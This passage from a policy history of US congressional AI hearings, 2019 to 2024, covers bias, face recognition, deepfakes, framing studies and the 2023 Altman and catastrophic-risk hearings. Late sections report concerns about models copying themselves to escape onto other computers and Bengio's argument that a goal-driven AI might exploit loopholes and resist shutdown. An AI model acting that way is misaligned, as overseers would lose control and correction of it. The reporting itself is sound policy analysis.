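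Schmidt testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 23 February 2021, and the commission published its final report on 1 March. On 12 March, two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on the report. Jim Langevin chaired the one on military technology and Stephen Lynch the one on national security. Both were Democrats, so the competition frame had continued after the Republicans lost their majority. The commissioners warned that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

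They asked Congress to double federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted about $35 billion for making chips in the United States, tighter controls on exports of chipmaking machines, more visas for skilled immigrants, a government academy to train technologists, and a White House council under the vice president to direct it all. They said the armed forces should be ready to use AI widely by 2025.

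The requests for research money and foreign talent were similar to those in Moore's 2016 statement. Those for chip factories and export controls were new, and these measures suited a contest with China alone better than one with the countries on Brockman's 2016 list, which included close allies.

The commissioners also proposed that security agencies assess the risks to privacy and civil rights before using an AI system, partly because they thought democracies needed to offer the world something better than Chinese surveillance. Like Hurd and Kelly, they treated rights as part of the contest with China. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted only humans to be able to order the launch of nuclear weapons.

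### The ethics hearing of June 2019

The House Science Committee returned to AI exactly a year after Brockman's testimony. Its new chair, the Texas Democrat Eddie Bernice Johnson, put ethics in the hearing's title. Her first examples of harm in the record, *Artificial Intelligence* (House Science Committee, 2019), are job adverts that discriminated by sex, police software that discriminated by race, and companies that targeted offers by postcode in ways that disadvantaged poorer people. She complained that the Trump administration's executive order on American leadership in AI treated ethics as "an add-on".

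She also argued that if the United States did not take ethics seriously, it would lose the chance to lead in setting international standards. Jim Baird of Indiana, who spoke for the Republicans, made nearly the same case. He mentioned bias and reliability, and warned that countries that "don't share our values" might otherwise set the standards. Baird also said that the committee would write a bipartisan bill on a national strategy, work that led to the National AI Initiative Act. The parties agreed on the goal and on research to reach it. Baird presented the government's role as supporting industry, while the ethics researchers on the panel wanted the government to regulate it.

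Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, asked for the most. She wanted companies and agencies to assess the effects of an algorithm before using it, and companies to give up trade-secret claims that kept outsiders from examining their systems. She also wanted the law to require companies to tell consumers when AI had a part in decisions about them, and to protect employees who reported problems or refused to work on a project. She thought better accuracy would not be enough, because even a flawless system for tracking vulnerable people would threaten their freedom.

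Clark, testifying for OpenAI again, described systems that were "good enough" to sell and asked whom they were good enough for. Image-recognition software that identified products from rich countries failed on products from poor ones. In one experiment, researchers added an elephant to a picture of a room, and the software began to mislabel other objects. Clark proposed that a federal agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly test systems and publish results on whom each one failed.

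The fourth witness, Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the innovation frame. Her team used AI to speed up the reporting of cancer cases and was analysing veterans' health and genetic records. She recommended addressing the ethical questions as the Human Genome Project had, with a programme on the legal and social effects of the research.

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, told the committee that a test of an Amazon face-analysis product had found error rates of 0 per cent for white men and 31 per cent for women of colour. She said an Amazon vice president had made false statements to discredit the research. She argued that companies should not be the main funders of such work, and that a 0.5 per cent tax on the revenue of six technology companies would raise more than $4 billion a year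 for research in the public interest.

### Face recognition, 2019 and 2020

Buolamwini measured how often software misjudged whether a face was male or female. Police mostly use face recognition to identify people by comparing a photograph with a database, so Amazon objected that her test revealed little about identification. The objection has some merit, since software can do badly at one task and well at the other. But Amazon sold both services, and only independent testing could show whether the weakness carried over to identification.

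In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran a crude test of identification, using Amazon's software to compare photographs of all members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about a fifth of Congress. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the software's default confidence threshold of 80 per cent, and that police should use a much higher one. A lower threshold produces more false matches as well as more true ones, so the objection was reasonable, but no law required police departments to change the default.

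One of the 28, Jimmy Gomez of California, sat on the House Oversight Committee, which held three hearings on face recognition. At the first, on 22 May 2019, the chair, Elijah Cummings, described how police in his home city, Baltimore, had used the technology on people protesting against a death in police custody. The witnesses included Buolamwini, the ACLU, two legal scholars and a former police chief. The ranking member, Jim Jordan of Ohio, a combative conservative, agreed with Cummings that the government should pause its use of the technology. Jordan worried about officials watching citizens without permission from elected representatives, while Cummings worried about unequal treatment by race.

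On 4 June the committee questioned the agencies. The Government Accountability Office reported that the FBI's face recognition unit could search more than 641 million photographs, including driving licence pictures from some states. Most of the people in those pictures had never been arrested, and many did not know the police could search their photographs.

The best evidence on identification came from NIST shortly before the third hearing, which Carolyn Maloney chaired on 15 January 2020 after Cummings's death. NIST had tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million images. In one-to-one matching, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. For many algorithms, the rate of false positives, or matches between two different people, was 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Algorithms developed in Asia often showed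 no such gap between Asian and white faces, so training data may explain part of the difference.

Charles Romine of NIST told the committee that results varied greatly between algorithms. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, and Jake Parker, from the security industry's trade association, saw this as good news because the most accurate products had small gaps, and they argued that buyers should choose those. Whittaker repeated the view she had given the Science Committee, that accuracy did not settle whether police or employers should use the technology at all. NIST's tests support Castro and Parker's claim about the technology, but they do not address Whittaker's question of whether these institutions should be allowed this power.

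### Deepfakes, June 2019

A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they never said or did. Hurd had mentioned the danger of deepfakes in April 2018, and he and Kelly gave it a few lines in their report. On 13 June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee held a whole hearing on it.

Three weeks earlier, a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, had spread widely online. Somebody had slowed the footage to make her seem drunk, which required no AI. Facebook left the video up with warnings attached. The committee's chair, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, used the case to ask what would happen in the 2020 election when anyone could make a far more convincing fake.

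His witnesses were Clark, the law professor Danielle Citron, the computer scientist David Doermann and Clint Watts, an expert on Russian propaganda. Doermann had run the Pentagon's research programme on detecting manipulated images. He explained that each improvement in detection shows forgers what to fix, so no detector stays reliable for long.

Citron described two kinds of harm. The first is to individuals, most of them women, whose faces people put into pornography without their consent. Her example was Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whom strangers threatened and harassed after such a video circulated. The second can occur without a fake, because once the public knows that anyone can fabricate a video, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is false. Citron and her co-author Robert Chesney called this advantage the "liar's dividend".

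Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. She wanted Congress to keep that protection only for companies that took reasonable steps against harmful material. The ranking member, Devin Nunes of California, suspected that companies that filtered out fakes would also remove conservative opinions. Members of both parties disliked the fakes, but relying on websites to remove them gave more power to companies that Republicans distrusted, which made agreement much harder than it had been on face recognition.

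The Intelligence Committee had taken up deepfakes because a foreign power could use them to disrupt an election, which is also a national security problem. The victims of deepfake pornography whom Citron described belonged to the ethics frame. The committee's usual work favoured the election scenario, although deepfake pornography was already harming private individuals in 2019.

### What members of Congress tweeted

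Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University (not the committee chair), measured how much members of Congress used each of three frames in tweets about AI, rather than in hearings. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected 1,477 of these tweets, posted from January 2017 to December 2019. He made a list of keywords for each frame and counted a tweet towards a frame if it contained at least one of them.

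A message could count towards several frames or none. The three totals add up to 1,017, so at least 460 messages (31 per cent) used none of the frames he was looking for.

| Messages by members of Congress | Number | Share of all AI messages | Extra messages a week when public tweeting rose | Change from usual level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All about AI | 1,477 | 100% | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
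| Ethics frame | 413 | 28% | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Innovation frame | 417 | 28% | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Competition frame | 187 | 13% | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Innovation and ethics look equally common over the whole period, but only innovation was common from the start. Ethics rose from almost nothing in early 2017 to about half of all AI messages by the end of 2019, when it overtook innovation. Competition also began near zero and reached about a quarter. Ethics and competition rose in the years when committees were holding hearings devoted to those subjects. However, a single keyword is enough to place a message in a frame, so a tweet that praised an "ethical" product would probably count as ethics.

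The right-hand columns of the table come from a test of whether the public led Congress. Schiff also collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, and added everything up by week. His basic model is a regression:

Cₜ = α + βPₜ + uₜ

Here Cₜ is the number of congressional messages in week t and Pₜ is the number of public tweets that week. The error term uₜ can carry over from one week to the next because busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, which would look like influence in an ordinary regression. The "extra messages" in the table are β multiplied by one standard deviation of Pₜ, a measure of how much public tweeting usually varied. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real link.

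When public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 22 per cent more than usual in the same week. The reverse link was much weaker, at 2.4 per cent. A rise in New York Times coverage was associated with 13 per cent more congressional messages. The link between the public and Congress was statistically significant only for the innovation frame. The public seemed to have no special influence on how much Congress talked about ethics, where scholars had expected ordinary people to matter most.

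A same-week link does not show which group acted first, so Schiff ran a second model in which each group's activity depends on what all three groups did in the previous two weeks. It produced the same pattern. Earlier public tweets explained about 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in congressional attention, and Congress had no such effect on the public.

The finding on innovation is sounder than the finding on ethics. The estimated effect for ethics was smaller but not close to zero, and Schiff allows that the public may have had some influence. Members typically posted less than one message a week using the competition frame, too few for the test to detect much. People who tweet with #AI are also not typical of the public, since many are enthusiasts or professionals. Only 5 per cent of their messages used the ethics frame, and 19 per cent used the innovation frame. News events may have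 prompted both the public and Congress.

Schiff's models also leave out elections. Democrats took over the House and its committees in January 2019, while the ethics frame was rising, and new chairs who held hearings on bias would naturally tweet about them. The change of majority may therefore explain part of the trend he found, but he did not separate the parties, so his data don't show whether it did.

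### Ethics in federal documents

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) studied how executive agencies wrote about AI in the same years. He coded 63 federal documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, paragraph by paragraph. The innovation frame appeared in 59 documents, the ethics frame in 57, and the competition frame, which he calls "geopolitical" in this paper, in 37. More than half of the documents used all three.

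He found that innovation was the most used frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. Ethics tended to appear in introductions and mission statements, and less often in passages on what the government should do. About 16 per cent of the policy problems named in the documents concerned fairness, inequality, rights, vulnerable groups or the match between AI and human values. Scandals over biased face recognition and wrongful arrests, which the Oversight Committee had spent three hearings on, hardly appeared.

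Agencies often presented ethics as a way to get people to use AI. Officials wanted privacy and transparency to build trust and so speed adoption, the same reasoning Wicker had used in December 2017. Schiff was the only coder, so nobody checked his judgement about where one frame ended and another began. He also left out hearings, which differ in that Whittaker and Buolamwini could propose disclosure rules and a tax on technology companies directly to Congress.

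Schiff's doctoral dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), also reports an experiment in which stories were as effective as technical information at getting state legislators to engage with AI policy. A witness like Citron, who could name a woman harmed by a deepfake, may therefore have been as persuasive as one who cited an error rate.

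## The Senate hearing with Sam Altman, May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six years after Cruz's first hearing. Anyone with a web browser could use it to answer questions or write essays, so members of Congress could try AI themselves before questioning witnesses about it. In March 2023 the company released GPT-4, a more capable model, and Elon Musk and other technologists soon signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.

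On 16 May Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired a hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" in the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Democrats held six of the subcommittee's eleven seats. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who had founded AI companies and often criticised the industry. Thirteen senators attended, four of them from outside the subcommittee, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The ranking member, Josh Hawley of Missouri, said they could not have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the public had barely noticed the technology.

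### What the House had heard in March

The House had already discussed many of the same issues. On 8 March Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired "Advances in AI: Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?" in a House Oversight subcommittee. She read an opening statement about the "ethical implications" of AI, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

Three of her four witnesses were Eric Schmidt, former chair of the National Security Commission on AI; Aleksander Mądry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and an IBM executive who spoke mainly about quantum computing. The House Oversight Committee's web page *Advances in AI* (2023) shows that the Democrats chose the fourth, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group.

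Schmidt called China's progress "a national emergency" and asked members to imagine a technology that taught and entertained people while carrying Chinese values. Hickok said the country lacked the laws and expertise to manage AI, and gave examples of bias in hiring, lending, health care and policing. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was worried about jobs. She pointed out that Microsoft had announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI days after saying it would lay off 10,000 people.

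Mace also asked whether AI could endanger humanity's existence. Mądry was not too worried about a *Terminator* scenario but feared something "more mundane", that companies would tune the new systems for profit and wide adoption, as they had with social media.

Mądry's most useful contribution, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's transcript *Advances in AI* (2023), was his description of an AI supply chain. A few companies can afford to build the large models at the top of the chain, and thousands of others build products on them. A hiring tool, for example, might use a general model to read applications. If the general model is biased or goes offline, every product that depends on it is affected, and it may be unclear who is liable. Regulators therefore have to decide whether to make rules for the few companies at the top or for the many that use their models, a question on which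 Altman and Montgomery disagreed in May.

### A cloned voice and an old regret

Blumenthal began by playing a recording in which software trained on his Senate speeches imitated his voice. ChatGPT had written the script, which warned about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality. When he asked ChatGPT why it had picked those themes, its answer cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights.

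In both March and May, the first words about AI's dangers came from a chatbot, which complicates coding hearings by the first problem the chair names. Blumenthal's own first example was a fake recording of him endorsing Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership. It belongs in the ethics frame because the harm is deception, although the example comes from foreign policy. He then raised housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud, and said his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs.

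He also proposed remedies before any witness had spoken. He said that companies should test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, that the law should ban some uses, and that companies should be liable for harm.

Senators of both parties cited social media to explain their urgency. Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment" and the result was predators and toxic content. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said the committee had approved four bills on online child abuse the week before, after almost two decades of delay. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, described a mother who complains three times to a company about an app that people are using to bully her child. The child dies, and the mother cannot sue because Section 230 protects the company.

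Altman agreed that Congress had handled social media badly but disputed the comparison with AI. He said that a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or reject what it writes, and that the text spreads only when somebody posts it elsewhere. He also said that OpenAI did not sell advertising and was so short of computer chips that it would be happy if people used its products less. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements, Altman said he "wouldn't say never".

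Marcus drew a legal distinction between social media companies, which reproduce what users write, and chatbots, which generate the content themselves. Altman did not claim that Section 230 protected OpenAI, but Marcus thought the law was unsettled. Hawley replied that Congress could easily settle it by stating that the protection did not cover generative AI.

### Three proposals

| Witness | What the government should control | New federal agency | Who should check the systems |
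|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | The most capable models, before release | Yes, to grant and withdraw licences | Independent auditors as well as companies |
| Montgomery | High-risk uses, such as in elections | No, though she later said she could imagine one | Companies, through impact assessments |
| Marcus | Release to very large numbers of people | Yes, at cabinet level | Independent scientists, before and after release |

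Altman explained his plan most clearly to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who had asked for two or three reforms in plain English. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass safety tests, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would audit the results.

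Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define the threshold above which AI models would need a licence. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to build a model, though the number would have to change as programmers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. That would be more accurate but harder to apply. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted the licences for future systems approaching AGI, and that rules such as labelling AI-generated images did not need a licensing agency.

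Montgomery wanted what IBM called "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The strictest rules would cover the most dangerous uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and, for high-risk uses, test for bias and assess the effects on the public. She cited the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as a similar approach. Graham could not believe that IBM saw no need for an agency to deal with "the most transformative technology maybe ever". Montgomery replied that existing regulators could act sooner. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed.

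Hirono found a more basic weakness in Montgomery's approach. A person can ask the same chatbot for a joke or for material to commit election fraud, so it has no single use for a regulator to classify. The approach works well for a system that only scores loan applications, because its use is known in advance, but less well for a general model, the kind of system that had prompted the hearing.

Marcus wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration applies to new medicines, with the power to recall a product afterwards. He also wanted independent scientists to have access to models and training data. Without the data, he said, a tester cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. He suggested a neutral international research organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. Durbin asked how such a body could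 get authority over every country, and Marcus said that was probably above his pay grade. Altman thought American power over the supply of advanced chips might persuade other governments to accept common standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

### How the frames appeared in the questions

Most of the hearing fell within the ethics frame. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Hawley cited research in which language models predicted survey answers from the news different groups consumed, and feared that campaigns or foreign governments would use such predictions to steer voters. Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern. Marcus added that a chatbot could shift people's views without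 anyone intending it.

Copyright fits none of the six frames well. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked who would pay the country singer Garth Brooks if OpenAI's software produced songs in his style. Altman agreed that artists should benefit, but when she asked him to promise not to train on their work without consent, he did not. Most of his answers about money and legal responsibility were similarly agreeable but noncommittal, as when he told Durbin he would "love to collaborate" on liability.

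Blumenthal moved the discussion from catastrophic risk to jobs, apparently without noticing. He quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman predicted that GPT-4 would automate some jobs entirely and that better ones would follow. Marcus then remarked that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. When pressed, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", but did not say how.

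Kennedy had joked about a "berserk wing" of the AI community that might kill everybody. Altman was partly answering him when he proposed testing whether models could copy themselves. Still, near the end Marcus said the participants had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it was right to spend most of the time on current dangers, but he also wanted Congress to prepare for more powerful systems. The subcommittee addressed catastrophic risk directly at its next hearing, in July.

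Children's safety came up mostly as a lesson from social media. Marcus described a chatbot that had advised someone pretending to be 13 on how to deceive her parents about travelling with a 31-year-old man. Ossoff warned Altman that the subcommittee would look "very harshly" on products that hurt children. OpenAI required users to be 18, or 13 with a parent's permission, but Altman admitted that children got around the rule and said the company tried to make the product safe for them.

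International competition, which had dominated Schmidt's testimony in March, came up here mostly as a reason for caution about regulation or a pause. Altman warned that a badly designed agency might slow American companies while China caught up. Blumenthal rejected the proposed six-month pause because adversaries would not stop. Marcus had signed the letter calling for the pause, but said he did so to draw attention to the problem, and that he wanted to delay releasing systems to something like 100 million people without outside review. None of the other witnesses or senators supported a pause.

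Nobody discussed the theft of a finished model by a foreign government, although licensing American developers would do little to control a stolen copy. Blumenthal said the hearing had not dealt with national security. No union or civil rights group had a witness, and *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that technology companies' representatives predominated across the subcommittee's series of hearings. Other groups could submit documents, and a report from Hickok's organisation fills more than 1,200 of the roughly 1,480 pages in the printed record.

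### Candour or a barrier to rivals

Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Some people thought the request was sincere, while others suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises, or at least rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

The best evidence of Altman's candour is that he asked for the burden of regulation to fall on his own company. He told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that regulators should put pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and he repeatedly asked senators to spare start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to use. He accepted that the agency should be able to put a company out of business. He told Kennedy that he owned no shares in OpenAI, which was governed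 by a non-profit. Marcus, who had just criticised OpenAI for drifting from its mission, volunteered that Altman's fears seemed sincere in person. A Brookings commentary, *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), treated the testimony as support for stricter rules.

Some of Altman's answers suggested self-interest, though he could also have been sincere. When Booker asked about a market with only a few leading developers, Altman saw dangers but also a benefit, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. His example of open access was OpenAI's own customers, the thousands of businesses building products on its models. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the new agency, Altman offered to send names.

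Christopher Penn, in his newsletter *Almost Timely News* (2023), advised readers to ask what anyone who lobbies for rules stands to gain, and argued that good open-source models had already made it too late to regulate models. The first point is a general suspicion and proves nothing about Altman. The second is a practical objection to licensing, although Altman meant his threshold for future models more powerful than those in circulation. In September, Fortune (2023) reported that many technology executives had a history of welcoming regulation in public while paying lobbyists to fight it.

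Altman's exemption for small developers answers only part of the complaint. A start-up could train modest models without a licence, but it would need one once its models approached OpenAI's, which is when it would become a serious rival. The cost of getting one might not matter much by then. Shahin Farshchi, a venture capitalist, told the House Science Committee in June that the most advanced generative models cost more than $100 million to train, and a few safety tests would add little to that. A slow agency could do more damage, especially if the people running it had come from the established companies.

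Marcus had also warned of regulatory capture, comparing it to "greenwashing" in which rules keep out the little players and nothing else changes. Hawley thought most agencies had been captured, and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue instead of creating a new agency. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade and does not suit harms spread across millions of small falsehoods. Hawley thought the threat of a lawsuit would be enough. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, supported liability and was open to an agency, but warned that companies would "run circles around" regulators who lacked scientists.

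The other witnesses' proposals also suited their own positions. IBM sold AI to businesses, so rules on uses would have fallen partly on its customers. Marcus, a scientist, wanted more money and influence for independent scientists. Altman's testimony therefore cannot show which motive was stronger. His later behaviour is better evidence. In May 2025 he told Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before release would be a mistake. A company trying to keep rivals out with a licensing law would have had reason to continue asking for one, but so would a company deeply worried about its future models.

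### From one agency to many committees

Four senators at the hearing, Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker, supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Five weeks later, on 22 June, the House Science Committee discussed much narrower measures. Its chairman, the Oklahoma Republican Frank Lucas, titled the hearing "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest". The first problem he named was America's shrinking lead. Of the ten universities that published the most AI papers, nine were Chinese. He wanted "proper safeguards without overregulation".

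The ranking member, Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, doubted that Congress knew enough to create a licensing system. She distinguished a licence, which is permission, from registration, which tells the government who is building what so that it can step in if necessary. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics specialist at Harvard, answered that if there were licences, only products above a certain scale should need them, so that students could still experiment.

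Clément Delangue, who ran Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, argued for rules on final uses. He said governments regulate the software in particular products, not software in general. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, replied to Lucas that with the largest models nobody may know the dangerous uses in advance. Hirono had raised the same objection, but Matheny offered a more detailed remedy, which did not need a new agency. Companies would report any training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the government's contracts with cloud providers would require developers to test large models.

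Matheny also linked safety to competition, arguing that an accident could destroy the American lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power, and that government testing would help American products win trust. Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University questioned the premise of a race with China. He told the committee that China's leaders were holding back chatbots because they worried about what the chatbots might say, and that fear of China should not deter oversight.

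The day before the hearing, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had announced a framework for AI policy. He thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), and in the autumn he and three colleagues held nine "Insight Forums" with invited guests. The first, on 13 September, was closed to the public. Meredith Whittaker, who had testified on face recognition and now led the foundation behind the messaging service Signal, said it was a meeting for staff who wanted "pictures with tech industry AI celebrities". The forums moved some of the debate out of the public record that studies of framing depend on.

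House committees meanwhile examined the parts of AI within their own jurisdictions. Mace's subcommittee examined federal agencies' use of AI in September and White House policy in December. In October, the House Energy and Commerce Committee began a series of hearings aimed at a national privacy standard (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023).

*New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023), published by the trade group Chamber of Progress, presents a study of testimony from 28 of that year's AI hearings. The study used a topic model, software that finds recurring subjects in text. Its author, Ruth Whittaker, concluded that lawmakers began the year discussing a new federal agency and ended it discussing a risk-based approach, sector by sector. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour.

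The group describes itself as a centre-left coalition of the technology industry. It says its corporate partners, which included Amazon, Google and Facebook at its launch in 2021, have no vote on its positions. The group also took part in the debate, writing to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May about the benefits of AI and complaining afterwards that senators saw the risks more clearly than the benefits. The outcome it reported, sector rules, would have suited many large companies better than a licensing agency. Its announcement contains no counts, no list of the 28 hearings and no test of the model's accuracy, so the size of either finding is unknown.

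The transcripts support the general direction, with two qualifications. First, committees can write rules only for subjects they control, so proposals would have become narrower as more committees held hearings, even if no member had changed position. Blumenthal and Hawley still wanted a licensing body in September. Second, Republicans ran the House and Democrats ran the Senate in 2023, so party differences in a pooled sample may partly reflect the subjects each chamber's chairs chose. Hawley and Greene, both Republicans, spent much of their time on jobs and manipulation, and Coons, a Democrat, worried about Chinese AI built to reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

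## Testimony on catastrophic risk, July 2023 to September 2024

Congress legislated on global catastrophes before any committee held a hearing focused on AI as a possible cause of one. In June 2022 Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who had been ranking member at Cruz's 2016 hearing, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in the Senate. It became law that December as part of the annual defence policy act. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess, at least every ten years, the risk of events that could set back civilisation worldwide or end the human species. The act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and "emerging technologies" among the possible causes. It does not name AI, but the first assessment, published by the research organisation RAND in October 2024, covered AI alongside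 the other five dangers.

Long-term risk had come up at hearings in 2016, 2018 and May 2023 but had little effect on members' questions. Two weeks after Altman's hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman and all three witnesses at the subcommittee's next hearing.

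### "Principles for Regulation", 25 July 2023

Blumenthal chaired again for the Democratic majority, with Hawley as ranking member. Five senators attended, compared with thirteen in May. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and ran a rival company, Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

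The first congressional hearing framed around catastrophic risk took place on 25 July 2023, although most of the questions were not framed that way. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Senator Blumenthal said that people he met kept calling AI "scary", and that what held their attention was the image of a machine out of control, copying itself and perhaps creating pandemic viruses. He wanted an agency that would both write rules and fund research into countermeasures, for example against a system that resisted being switched off. Barbara Comstock had also raised loss of control when she opened the June 2018 hearing, but only to set it aside. Blumenthal treated it as a reason to legislate, and his witnesses had come to talk about it.

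In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) listed bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation as present risks, large-scale misuse of science as a risk two to three years away, and loss of control over autonomous systems as a more distant risk. Most of his testimony dealt with the misuse of science, mainly biology.

Some steps in making a biological weapon cannot be learned from Google or textbooks, and the shortage of people who know them protects the public. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to study whether AI could supply this knowledge. The researchers found that existing systems could fill in some of the steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place, there was a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, enabling many more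 people to carry out a large-scale attack.

Amodei based the extrapolation on three trends. The number of chips used to train a leading model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling every year. Together, these trends imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. These figures measure the inputs to training, not a model's ability to guide someone through laboratory work. Amodei described the biology study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. Anyone without a briefing had to take his word for the link between growth in training inputs and the ability to guide laboratory work.

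He recommended securing the supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the finished models on companies' servers; requiring new models to pass safety tests during training and before release; and funding the science of testing AI, which he considered far less developed than the testing of cars or aircraft. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests. He also wrote that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome", but no senator asked him about that statement.

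### Bengio and Russell on losing control

Bengio had once expected human-level AI in a few decades to a century, but he now put it between a few years and a couple of decades away. He worried most about a timeline of around five years, because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need longer to prepare.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, compared giving an AI system a goal with writing a contract to explain how people might lose control of AI. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a contractor can obey its wording and defeat its purpose. A machine can do the same with a badly specified goal. If it is capable enough, it may also work out that it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off, and so resist shutdown even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. People usually close loopholes after someone has exploited them, which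 is too late if the first exploitation does irreparable harm.

He wanted licences for people and organisations working with very capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing, bans on powerful systems that could not be shown to be safe, and a treaty with a supporting United Nations agency. Because some people would ignore any rule, he also proposed a network of secure non-profit laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI, spread across several democracies in case one stopped being democratic. He told Blumenthal that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", a figure he attributed to his own calculations but did not explain.

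*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) gave no date for AGI. Russell doubted that more data and computing power would be enough, and listed three missing breakthroughs: a consistent internal model of the world, a way to build up discoveries over time, and planning over long periods. He noted that language models still failed at adding long numbers after millions of examples. But he warned against relying on such doubts. He cited Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

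Russell explained the control problem a little differently from Bengio. He said engineers used to give a machine an objective and risk choosing the wrong one, as King Midas did, but with language models they do not know what the objective is. The models learn to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell, win office or find a spouse, so a model may pick up those aims too.

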